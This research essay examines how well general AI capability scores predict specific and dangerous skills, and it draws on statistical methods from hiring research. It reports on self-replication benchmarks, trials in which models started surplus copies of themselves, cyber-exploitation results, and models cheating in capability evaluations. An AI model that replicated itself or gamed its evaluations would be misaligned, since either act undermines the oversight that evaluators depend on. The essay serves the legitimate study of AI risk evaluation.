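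The ADeLe Team instead defines the abilities in advance. Its system rates questions on 18 scales, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences, and builds a profile of each model from the model's results. The researchers used these profiles to predict which questions 15 models would answer correctly in unfamiliar types of task. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the system gave the first a higher chance of success about 80% of the time. This is useful for predicting which questions a model will fail, but it does not show how much a general score misses when it is used to rank models.

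### One deep ability or many separate ones?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" one, developers have to work on many independent abilities separately, and the scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all of them.

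AI systems have had both narrow and broad abilities. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, which learned only to predict the next word of text, outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks.

Spearman and Thomson had much the same argument about human intelligence. Correlations couldn't settle it then, and they can't settle it for AI models, because both explanations lead to the same equation:

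skill = loading × common cause + specific part

In the deep explanation, the common cause is an ability inside the model, while in the contingent one it could be the developer's budget. Suppose richer developers spend more on training for every skill, and each skill has a loading of .85 on that spending. Every pair of skills will then correlate .72. A single ability with the same loadings would produce the same correlations, so factor analysis would give the same result in both cases.

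To separate the two explanations, a researcher could take two copies of a model, train one further on programming alone, and test both on unrelated tasks. Widespread gains would support the deep explanation, while gains only in programming would support the contingent one. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether results on it follow the general factor. This would require no extra training, but outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure which benchmarks qualify.

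The evidence is indirect and mixed. Ho and colleagues examined three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family were trained on the same kind of data with the same method, but with different amounts of computing power. On average, using ten times as much computing power raised the capability score by about 0.4, more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This increase didn't require separate work on each skill, which favours the deep explanation. But the training text presumably included material relevant to most of the benchmarks, so the result doesn't show whether a skill absent from the data would also have improved.

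Epoch AI sees the difference between Claude and OpenAI's models as slight evidence against broad transfer between skills. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if every improvement carried over to all other skills. There is probably some transfer between skills and a good deal of separate work on each.

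### Is training for benchmarks like coaching?

A coach can raise a student's score on a mathematics test by teaching more mathematics, which improves the skill the test is meant to measure, or by drilling the test's most common question types, which may improve little else. AI developers can do the equivalent of both, and they can also train a model on the actual questions, deliberately or by accident. A model that has memorised the answers may fail when someone changes the names or wording in a problem.

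Ilić and Gignac therefore leave open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise a model acquired in training. They cite a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman issued in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy!. Detterman proposed giving computers a new set of IQ tests. Programmers could add data and algorithms to suit the tests in the easier version, but not in the harder one.

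Hardy and colleagues give an example of training that improved one skill but not the others. They separated the general factor from factors specific to each benchmark, including a benchmark that tests whether models follow precise instructions. They estimated how each factor changed with model size and with instruction tuning, which is extra training on example requests and good responses.

| Difference between models | General factor | Instruction-following factor |
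|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | +1.05 | −0.08 |
| Instruction tuning | −0.22 | +1.82 |

Tuned models were much better at following instructions, though no better in general. Model size was associated with better general performance but not with this skill. These results come from comparing existing models rather than from an experiment, so other differences between the models may have contributed. The gain may be a real improvement, since following instructions is useful in itself. But it suggests that targeted training can raise a benchmark score without raising the general factor.

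Combining many benchmarks protects against this only if the training is narrow. Suppose a general score is the average of ten benchmarks, each pair of which correlates .72. Raising the result on one benchmark by two standard deviations raises the general score by only 0.23 of its own standard deviation, while raising all ten by that much raises it by 2.3. Krakauer notes that AI laboratories train towards known benchmarks and that benchmark designers respond to what models can already do, a cycle that ordinary psychological testing does not have.

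Training for benchmarks distorts rankings when some developers do more of it than others, as faking does on an integrity test when some applicants fake more. A model trained heavily for the benchmarks could rank above one that is better at tasks neither developer trained for.

### Skills that no developer trains for

Developers have no commercial reason to teach autonomous replication. How well a general score predicts this skill depends partly on which explanation of the general factor is right. In the example with loadings of .85, an untrained skill that depends on the common cause as much as the other skills do would correlate about .83 with the average of ten benchmarks. If the common cause is spending and nobody spends anything on that skill, the correlation could be zero.

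Real dangerous skills probably fall between these extremes, even if the contingent explanation is right. To copy itself to another server, a model needs to write code, operate a computer and recover from errors, and developers train for all of these because customers want them. The ability to replicate could therefore rise with the general score even if no common ability underlies both. This inference assumes that a model can combine skills it learned separately. If replication also requires a skill that no benchmark covers and no customer pays for, a high general score would be much weaker evidence that the model can replicate.

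## How well does a general score predict results among AI models released close together?

Hiring researchers usually study people who are more alike than the full pool of applicants, so the correlations they find are too low. AI researchers often have the opposite problem because they put weak models from several years ago in the same sample as today's strongest ones. The newer models score higher on almost any measure of ability, so the correlation between two measures can be much higher in such a sample than among models released this autumn.

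Epoch AI notes that the range of model release dates affects the correlations in its own data. It compared 15 benchmarks using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two tests order the same models. The median was .79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and .68 for benchmarks in different categories. But METR's time horizon, one of the measures, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models released that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models follow long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that their order can differ between benchmarks. In a shorter note on the same analysis, Epoch AI adds that old models help explain some high correlations for METR's measure and for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, even though current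 models do differ on them.

### Using the range formula in reverse

An evaluator who has a correlation from models of all ages, and wants one for current models, needs a U-ratio below 1, whereas in hiring it is usually above 1. Case II, the standard correction for range restriction, then lowers the correlation instead of raising it. Suppose the general score correlates .90 with some outcome across all models:

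| Spread of current models' general scores | Correlation among current models | Reduction in uncertainty about one model | Chance that the higher-scoring of two models does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as all models | .90 | 56% | 86% |
| Half | .72 | 30% | 76% |
| A third | .57 | 18% | 69% |
| A quarter | .46 | 11% | 65% |

The last column assumes that both measures follow a bell curve and that someone picks the two models at random.

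The correlation falls even though the forecasts are as accurate as before. Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models. With a correlation of .90, forecasts based on the general score miss by about 4.4 points, both across all models and among current ones. But if current models have only a third of the spread in general scores, their outcomes vary by just 5.3 points. Guessing the average for every current model would then be only slightly less accurate than using the score.

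The same arithmetic applies to Ho and colleagues' index, which explained 85% of the variance in METR's time horizon across models released over several years. If the relation stayed the same, the index would explain about 39% among models whose index scores were a third as spread out.

The spread in capability depends on which models an evaluator compares. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), also by Zhu, reports a rank correlation of .88 between capability and release date across 757 models. If the ordinary correlation is about the same, models released on the same date have just under half the spread of the whole set. Leading models from different companies would have an even narrower spread, plausibly a third or a quarter of the whole set's, although no source here measures it.

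Models released close together can also have very different general scores. Krakauer used five benchmarks to place models on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 58, while Llama 2 70B Chat, released four months later, scored 0. Including different effort settings widens the range too. Even a study of a single month's releases may therefore cover a wide range if it includes small models or several settings, and its correlation would again overstate how well the general score predicts results among the leading models.

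### Where the formula goes wrong

Case II assumes that the outcome rises in a straight line with the general score, that results scatter equally around the line at every score, and that the narrower group differs from the wider one only because someone selected on the general score. Each of these assumptions can fail for AI models.

The straight-line assumption fails for skills with a threshold. If every model with a general score above 60 completes a task and every model below 60 fails it, the general score doesn't help predict success among models that score between 70 and 80, because all of them succeed. Among models between 55 and 65, it separates success from failure perfectly. The formula would wrongly give a moderate correlation for both groups.

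Tests that are too easy or too hard also make it difficult to rank models. On the S-shaped curves Epoch AI fits, a wide range of index values corresponds to almost the same result near 0% or 100%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the top models apart. A saturated test may still correlate strongly with a general score across all models, because the old ones fail it and the new ones pass, even though it can't reliably rank the new ones.

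Random error also matters more in a narrow group. Suppose a test has a reliability of .95 across all models, so error accounts for 5% of the variance in results. If current models' results have only a third of the overall standard deviation, the same error accounts for 45% of their variance, and the reliability drops to .55. For example, Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, split saved answers from competition mathematics into two halves and looked at pairs of models that both scored at least 95% in the first half and differed by a single correct answer. In the second half, the order reversed in 8 of 32 comparisons.

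More benchmarks can offset some of this error. *The Price of Intelligence* found that capability estimates were more precise for the newest models, even though saturation could have made them less precise. The uncertainty for models released in 2026 was about half that for 2024 models, because laboratories and leaderboards run the leading models on more tests.

The assumption about selection is the easiest to overlook. An evaluator who looks only at recent models is selecting by date. Newer models may do better on an outcome for reasons that the general score doesn't capture, such as new training data for that task. An extreme case has two generations with equal numbers of models. The new generation is four standard deviations better than the old one on both the general score and the outcome, but the two measures are unrelated within each generation. The correlation across all the models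 is .80. Case II would estimate the correlation within a generation as .51, although it is actually zero.

Related models can also distort the comparison between a wide group and a narrow one. If the old models in a sample come from many developers and the new ones from three or four, the correlation among the new models may mainly reflect differences between those few developers.

### Correlations after allowing for release date

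The formula gives only an estimate. Krakauer removed the effect of time from real data by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's results by release date and analysing how far each model was above or below it. Date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance on each of the five benchmarks. After this adjustment, the first component's share of the variance in 19 models' results fell from 90% to 77%. With five benchmarks, that corresponds to a drop in the average correlation from about .87 to .71. (Krakauer gives the starting figure as .82, but that is the average for a wider set of eight benchmarks.) All ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, so shared progress over time explains only part of the general factor.

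*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that the pattern is not due only to old models. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and repeated its main analyses separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. Eight of nine findings held in both halves. The ninth was in the same direction but was no longer statistically clear in the smaller samples. In each half, benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, correlated with each other as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability did.

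These results are limited evidence about today's leading models. The later half still covered a wide range, including both a one-billion-parameter Falcon model and a version of xAI's Grok 4. The comparison also uses differences between average correlations, which would have stayed the same if every correlation had fallen by the same amount.

Lin and Lin come much closer to the comparison an evaluator needs to make. They used results that Artificial Analysis had published by November 18, 2026, including those of 19 models released since the start of October. They left out one of nine benchmarks at a time, ranked the models on the other eight, and kept pairs from the upper half that were no more than three places apart. They then checked which model in each pair did better on the missing benchmark. A general score based on the other eight benchmarks got the order right about 71% of the time,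 compared with 69% for a score based on four and 50% for guessing.

The 209 comparisons reuse only about ten models, so the true error rate could be much higher or lower. The pairs were also chosen to be close, and a general score would do better on random pairs from the same group. Still, an error rate of about three in ten is high for deciding which of two leading models has a particular skill, and the missing benchmark was an ordinary commercial one.

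### Zhu's test of economic benchmarks

The most detailed study of release date and general scores is Zhu's analysis of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on July 6, 2026. It covers twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one effort or reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks are economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work: professional assignments, command-line tasks, banking procedures and other jobs that require software tools. The main analyses use only the 96 configurations that had results on all twelve benchmarks.

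Zhu fixed the hypotheses and their thresholds before collecting the data. The plan became public only afterwards, so the evidence for its timing comes from the computer's file records.

| Hypothesis | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The first factor holds more than 50% of the variance the benchmarks share | 74.5% | Supported |
| Release date explains at least 30% of the variance in that factor | 50.5% | Supported |
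| Adjusting for date lowers the factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Narrowly missed |
| The economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | They did not | Not supported |
| Several factors predict economic results better than one average score | 81% of variance against 77% | Supported for linear methods only |

To adjust for date, Zhu removed each benchmark's straight-line trend over time and repeated the factor analysis. The first factor's share of common variance dropped from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3, so it includes zero. The result also depends on what counts as one model. When Zhu kept only the best setting of each model, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points, a drop that would have passed the threshold.

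The last hypothesis bears most directly on whether a single general score is enough. Zhu hid the results of one economic benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden results, while three factors extracted from them explained 81%. The gain was statistically clear overall and for three of the four economic benchmarks individually. It was slightly larger, on average, for the eight other benchmarks, so the general score left out predictive information across the whole set, not only for economic tasks.

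The gain appeared with two linear methods, which combine the predictors in a weighted sum. With two tree-based methods, which divide models into groups by a series of cut-off points, the three factors did worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks, by about five or six times the linear gain. The tree-based methods made larger errors to begin with, and 96 configurations are few for such methods, so Zhu has some reason to trust the linear result. But the plan did not specify a method, and the result depends on which one is used. The evidence that several factors beat one average is therefore fairly weak.

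The 77% figure also calls for caution because the predictors included benchmarks related to the hidden one. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the average still included the other three. One of the remaining eight benchmarks, a harder set of command-line tasks, was also closely related to an economic benchmark. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test. A skill with no closely related benchmark in the general score would probably be harder to predict.

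Part of the 77% also reflects progress over time. Release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variance in the economic benchmarks. If the average score captures everything that timing and scale do, it explains about 58% of the remaining variance. That corresponds to a correlation of about .76 among models alike in date and scale, compared with .88 across the whole sample. This rough calculation from Zhu's published figures suggests that an average score is still useful for predicting performance on ordinary work tasks within a generation, though less so than the full sample implies.

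### Which models is the forecast about?

The dispute over Sackett and colleagues' lower estimate for ability tests was partly about which people the estimate should describe. AI evaluators likewise need to decide which models they want to describe before they choose or correct a correlation. They could include every model released since 2019, this year's releases at every size, or only the five strongest models available today.

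Sackett's group advises against correcting for range without a sound basis, which is cautious in hiring. But when an evaluator applies a correlation from models of all ages to current ones, skipping the correction makes the general score look like a better predictor than it is. If nobody knows the right U-ratio, it would be safer to try several plausible values and see whether the decision changes.

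Measuring the correlation directly among current models avoids the correction but leaves very few models to compare. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways of measuring how persuasive models are, used 15 models and estimated the standard error of a rank correlation at about .27 when the true value is near zero. With eight models, the standard error would be about .38. The researchers deliberately chose models of widely varying ability, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to get enough statistical power. That range suits a comparison of measurement methods, but a correlation from such a sample would not show how well a general score distinguishes among the leading models.

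The choice of group also depends on whether the evaluator wants to know when models in general will gain a skill or which of today's models already have it. A general score can be good for forecasting the timing but poor for identifying which models have the skill. Suppose models tend to gain some skill at around 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but individual models gain it earlier or later with a standard deviation of 7 points. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, 7 points is six months of progress, and a forecast that accurate would be very useful to a government planning its safeguards.

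An evaluator comparing two models that score 170 and 172 would learn much less from their scores. If the variation follows a bell curve, the first model has a 50% chance of having the skill and the second has a 61% chance. Both need testing, and the two-point difference hardly affects which to test first.

A weak correlation among current models can lead an evaluator to underestimate how much a skill depends on general ability. If ten leading models have similar general scores, those scores may show almost no relation to the skill even when it depends heavily on general ability. The next generation could then be much better at the skill, which would surprise an evaluator who had concluded that general progress was irrelevant.

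### Forecasting beyond the strongest model

Estimating a correlation for current models from a larger set at least describes models that exist, but developers and governments often want to know about a future model stronger than any yet tested. They can't learn this from any range correction, because Case II assumes that the relation keeps the same shape, and there are no results above the strongest model to test that assumption.

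The S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use shows how badly a general score can predict results. In a hypothetical example, two tests have the same slope of 4, but one is harder. The strongest current model scores close to zero on both, and the next model improves by 1.05 on Ho and colleagues' scale, the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

| Test | Strongest current model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
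| Hard | 1.5% | 50% |
| Very hard | 0.03% | 1.8% |

In 100 attempts at each test, the current model would probably succeed once or twice on the hard test and never on the very hard one. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so an evaluator could not tell which test the next model would pass half the time. Results from older models would not help, because they would be even closer to zero. Knowing the next model's exact general score would not help either, because the evaluator still would not know how difficult each test is.

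Time horizons have a similar weakness. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, which METR estimates by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's results. When METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to nine existing benchmarks, many of the estimates fell outside the range of task lengths in the benchmarks. Those estimates depend on the curve keeping its shape at task lengths that weren't tested.

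Predicting withheld results, as Zhu did, is a weaker check on such forecasts than it appears. Zhu divided the configurations into five groups and predicted each group from the other four, so most predictions drew on models released later than the one being predicted, which a forecaster never has. A better test would fit the relation using only models released before a certain date, predict the results of later ones, and repeat this for several dates. Success would show that the relation had held through earlier jumps in ability, but it could still fail at the next one, particularly if developers start training directly for the skill or change how they build models.

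## Can a general score forecast autonomous replication and other dangerous skills?

Before choosing a test, a hiring psychologist usually does a job analysis, which breaks the job into tasks and identifies the skills each one needs. AI evaluators can do the same for autonomous replication. Replication requires several skills, and a model that lacks any one of them will fail, so a general score predicts replication differently than it predicts an average over many tasks. In the few direct tests so far, general scores have forecast ordinary benchmark results to within about ten percentage points, but they seem less closely related to replication.

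### A job analysis of replication

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built RepliBench, a benchmark that breaks replication into parts. Its 20 tests sample the work itself instead of measuring a general trait. They cover four stages: obtaining a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that define it), obtaining computing power and the money to pay for it, getting the copy to run on new machines, and keeping it running there.

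AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to start copies and keep them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tests are simplified and a real attempt would have to go undetected throughout.

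General scores rose quickly over the same period, so they would almost certainly correlate with these results. Nobody outside AISI can calculate how strongly, because the institute doesn't name the models it tested. A correlation across those two and a half years would also be weak evidence that general scores predict differences between models released in the same month.

More recently, two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), found in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests, as could stronger models. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that the researchers had removed some security steps. According to a Chinese news article, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), GLM-5.2 made five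 attempts to spread a smaller model to eight machines on an isolated network, reaching all eight in four attempts and seven in the other.

GLM-5.2 was not one of the strongest models. In AISI's cyber tests, it performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An evaluator who tested only the highest-scoring models would have missed it, just as they would have missed GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox.

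Zhou and Freeman found that smaller models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. So training a model in each skill separately does not guarantee that it can combine them. The difference between larger and smaller models also suggests that general ability matters for replication. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

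### When every step has to work

An employee can usually make up for a weakness. An electrician who is excellent at wiring but slow with paperwork may still get a good rating. But an AI system that fails at one stage of autonomous replication can't make up for it by doing well at another.

Suppose a task has five steps, and a model has a 90% chance of completing each. If failures are independent, it completes the whole task 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. If its chance on one step is only 10%, it completes the task 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 6.6% of the time, though its average over the five steps is still 74%. A model with a 74% chance on every step would have the same average but complete the task 22% of the time.

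| Chance of completing each of five steps | Chance of completing the whole task |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

Raising the success rate on every step from 30% to 50% adds only 3 percentage points to the chance of completing the whole task, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 42. If a general score tracks the average success rate per step, it can rise steadily for years while the chance of completing the task stays near zero and then climbs quickly. Fixing a single weak step has a similar effect. Raising the 10% step to 90% increases the average by 16 points, but the success rate on the whole task rises from 6.6% to 59%.

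An average of 60% on RepliBench therefore doesn't mean that a model would replicate 60% of the time. If its success rates at the four stages were 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, the average would be 60% but the chance of completing all four would be about 9%. (These stage figures are invented.)

Cyberattacks have the same structure. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's article *That Mythos moment* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69%) in a simulated corporate attack that AISI had designed, but finished only three of ten attempts. If every step had a 96.3% chance of success and the first failure ended the attempt, the results would be fairly similar: a model would finish 30% of attempts and complete 18 steps on average. With a 90% chance on each step, it would finish only 3% of attempts.

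Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview fully completed AISI's other simulated network in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Because the earlier models' results were identical, a forecaster could not have used them to tell how close the next model was to succeeding.

The multiplication assumes that failures are independent, but they may not be. If one weakness causes all of them, the chance of completing the task could be as high as the chance of completing its hardest step. A model that notices a mistake can also try again. With three tries at each step, a 10% chance becomes 27% and a 90% chance becomes 99.9%, so the model in the first example would complete the task about 27% of the time instead of 6.6%. The ability to recover from errors may therefore matter more than skill at any single step, and a benchmark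 that allows one short answer per question hardly measures it. Some errors can't be undone, though, such as alerting the people who run a network.

A low success rate is also less reassuring for replication than for most jobs. An AI system that fails 93.4% of the time would still have a 74% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

### How well have general scores predicted other skills?

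Research on this question grew out of work on predicting benchmark results from the computing power used in training. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues found that one principal component explained about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores, and they used the top three components to predict other results. Owen found that year that total performance on a large set of tasks was predictable, but performance on individual tasks was not. "Safetywashing", also from 2024, found that many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with a general capability score.

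In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test. They sorted 38 models by release date, fitted the relation on the earlier ones and predicted the results of the later ones. They repeated this with more models in the earlier group. The outcomes were scores on six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. One of their general scores was the first principal component of the five benchmarks not being predicted. Another was a rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

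| Predictor | Typical error |
|---|---|
| First component of the other benchmarks | 6.8 points |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 8.0 points |
| Computing power used in training | 10.2 points |
| Release date | 14.6 points |

These are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. Predicting from the first component instead of the release date cut the error by more than half, so the general score carried information beyond a model's age.

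These forecasts used the later models' actual general scores, which aren't available for a model that doesn't exist yet. Pimpale's team therefore also forecast the general score from the release date, then used that forecast to predict the best benchmark results at a given time. The typical error was 8.2 points with the first component as the general score and 9.5 with the Chatbot Arena rating, compared with 12.5 when they predicted the benchmark directly from the date. But predicting the Chatbot Arena rating from computing power, and then the benchmark from the rating, gave an error of 19.7 points, compared with 11.9 from computing power alone.

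An error of eight percentage points hardly matters when predicting whether a model will score closer to 30% or 70%, but it matters a great deal if even a 5% success rate would be dangerous. The evidence also comes from ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, and some of the forecasts extended only two months ahead.

The researchers then forecast scores on three benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to complete long tasks. One was Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. For models with well-developed tools, they expected a score of 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Epoch AI concluded that the model had essentially reached the top of the Cybench scale. The central forecast was about eight months too late, and the result barely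 fell inside the interval.

One result can't show whether the intervals were generally too narrow. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too cautious, because they fitted it mostly to models that predated reasoning models. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, their small sample left a wide interval for when models would match human experts, from August 2025 to May 2033.

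### General scores and replication in 18 models

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has the best public data for comparing general ability with replication. The lab gave 18 models the same general benchmarks and the same replication test. It ran some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 21 settings in all.

In the replication test, each model ran an online service on a cluster of computers and had to keep it working as demand grew. The laboratory did not ask the model to copy itself, but gave it the tools to start more copies and share the load between them. The laboratory ran ten trials per setting and recorded how often the model started at least one copy, and how often it started more copies than the task needed.

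We calculated the following comparison from the published results. The general score is the average of 11 benchmark scores, each rescaled so that the weakest setting gets 0 and the strongest gets 1.

| Model | General score | Trials with at least one copy | Trials with too many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | .97 | 90% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .89 | 50% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | .85 | 100% | 0% |
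| Qwen 2.5 72B | .49 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .47 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | .47 | 80% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .18 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .00 | 0% | 0% |

Across all 21 settings, the general score has a validity coefficient of .65 for starting at least one copy, with a 95% interval from .31 to .85. Without the two weakest models, which never made a copy, the coefficient falls to .36, with an interval from −.11 to .70. Much of the first figure therefore comes from the difference between those two models and the rest. Both intervals are too narrow because many of the settings are related.

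Two Llama models had the same general score, yet one made copies in eight of ten trials and the other in none. The replication test was too easy to distinguish between models at the top of the range, since seven of the ten highest-scoring settings made a copy every time. The general score predicted copying better within a model family. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the share of trials with a copy rose from 0% to 40% to 100% as the models got larger.

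The coefficient for making too many copies is only .19. The Claude models never did this, while some Qwen models with lower general scores did it in every trial. Whether a model stops at the number of copies it needs seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on its general ability.

The .65 doesn't measure how well a general score predicts autonomous replication. The models already had permission to manage the cluster, so the test left out most of the difficult stages in RepliBench. The test also combined skill with willingness, because a model that could copy itself but chose not to would count as a failure.

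Measures of other dangerous skills also agree only partly. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological hazards. It measured what each model knew, how well it resisted pressure to help with misuse, and how useful its answers were when it did comply. The rank correlations among the three measures ranged from .33 to .56. With only 12 models, even the highest correlation has a 95% interval from about zero to .86. The study therefore can't establish that the three are nearly unrelated, but it doesn't support substituting one for the others.

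A model's resistance to misuse depends on its safeguards as well as its skill. AISI found that models' scores on graduate-level science questions explained only about 10% of the variance in their resistance to attacks. A general score is therefore a poor guide to what a hostile user can get out of a model, though it may give some idea of what the model knows.

### When one skill runs ahead of the trend

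Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in the code, while exploiting it means working out how to use that mistake to do something the software shouldn't allow. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the two skills in June 2026 and reached a different conclusion about each.

For exploitation, it combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a specialised version of its capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The gap between the two models became clear only on newer, harder tests. Some people had judged them roughly equal, partly because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored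 near the top of the older benchmarks.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May, after Anthropic gave some companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they looked harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

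The seven months measure how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the past trend in cyber skills. They don't show that its cyber skills improved faster than its general ability, although the case is often read that way. If the model was also seven months ahead in general ability, its general score would have predicted the jump. Testing that would require comparing its positions on the cyber and general indexes, which the review doesn't do. The case does show that a forecast based on dates alone can be off by more than half a year, and that two closely related skills can improve by different amounts in one model.

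Persuasion offers clearer evidence that a skill can separate from general ability. AISI found that larger models were better at changing people's political views, as general scores would predict. But extra training specifically for persuasion had a bigger effect than size, and some small open models with that training could rival much larger ones. General scores will therefore be least accurate for models deliberately trained for a particular skill.

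### How much of the problem is noise in the tests?

A weak correlation may also mean that the dangerous-capability test measures the capability poorly. AI evaluators can correct for its unreliability with the formula that hiring researchers use for supervisors' ratings, but the formula requires an estimate of the test's reliability, which is much harder to get.

The simplest source of error is having few runs or few tasks. A model with a 6.6% chance of completing a task has about an even chance of failing ten times in a row. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. Three successes out of ten, the result for Mythos Preview, are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. More runs reduce this error, but not the error from having few tasks. If a model's success rates on 11 tasks have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, its average has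 a standard error of about 11 points, however many times it attempts each task.

Repeated runs can be used to estimate one part of the noise, the chance differences between trials. In the Shanghai AI Lab data, these differences account for only about 6% of the variance in how often models copied themselves, and correcting for them raises the coefficient from .65 to .67. All ten trials used the same task, tools and instructions, so the small correction does not show that the test would give similar results with different ones.

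Those choices can greatly change the result. The laboratory also told four of the models that they were not allowed to use or interfere with the cluster's resources.

| Model | Made a copy, original instructions | Made a copy, after the added restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B, no reasoning | 100% | 90% |
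| o4-mini | 90% | 20% |

Much of this change probably reflects willingness rather than skill. Even so, one added sentence separated three models that had tied for first place.

A model's performance also depends on its scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and edit files. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold, and it solved about 33% of the problems in a test of fixing software bugs. With the best public scaffold, the same model solved 62%. That difference is more than three times the typical error in their forecasts. When AISI improved one model's scaffold, the model's score on AISI's cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 points, and it needed only 13% as much computing to reach a 25% success rate.

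Scores also depend on how much computing evaluators let a model use on each task. AISI reported in 2026 that raising this limit changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. If an evaluator raises the limit between one generation of models and the next, some of the measured improvement will come from the higher limit. Undetected cheating can also raise scores. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and evaluators who miss this will credit models with skills they haven't shown.

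The correction for supervisors' ratings deals with random error, but an inadequate scaffold or a tight computing limit lowers a model's result every time. If this bias is equal for all models, it only makes their results too low, but an unequal bias also changes their ranking, as faking does on integrity tests. Dividing by a reliability figure can't restore the correct ranking.

Jin and colleagues give an example of both scoring problems. Three human experts agreed closely about how harmful the models' answers were. An automated judge's scores averaged 18 points higher than the experts' on a 100-point scale, and its ranking of the answers correlated .63 with theirs. Subtracting 18 points would correct the average but not the differences in ranking.

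If the test's reliability hasn't been measured, the corrected correlation depends on a guess. An observed correlation of .50 becomes .56 with an assumed reliability of .80, and .79 with an assumed reliability of .40. The second figure would make the general score look like a strong predictor, although only the guess changed. If every model fails every run, the results don't vary, so there is no correlation to correct.

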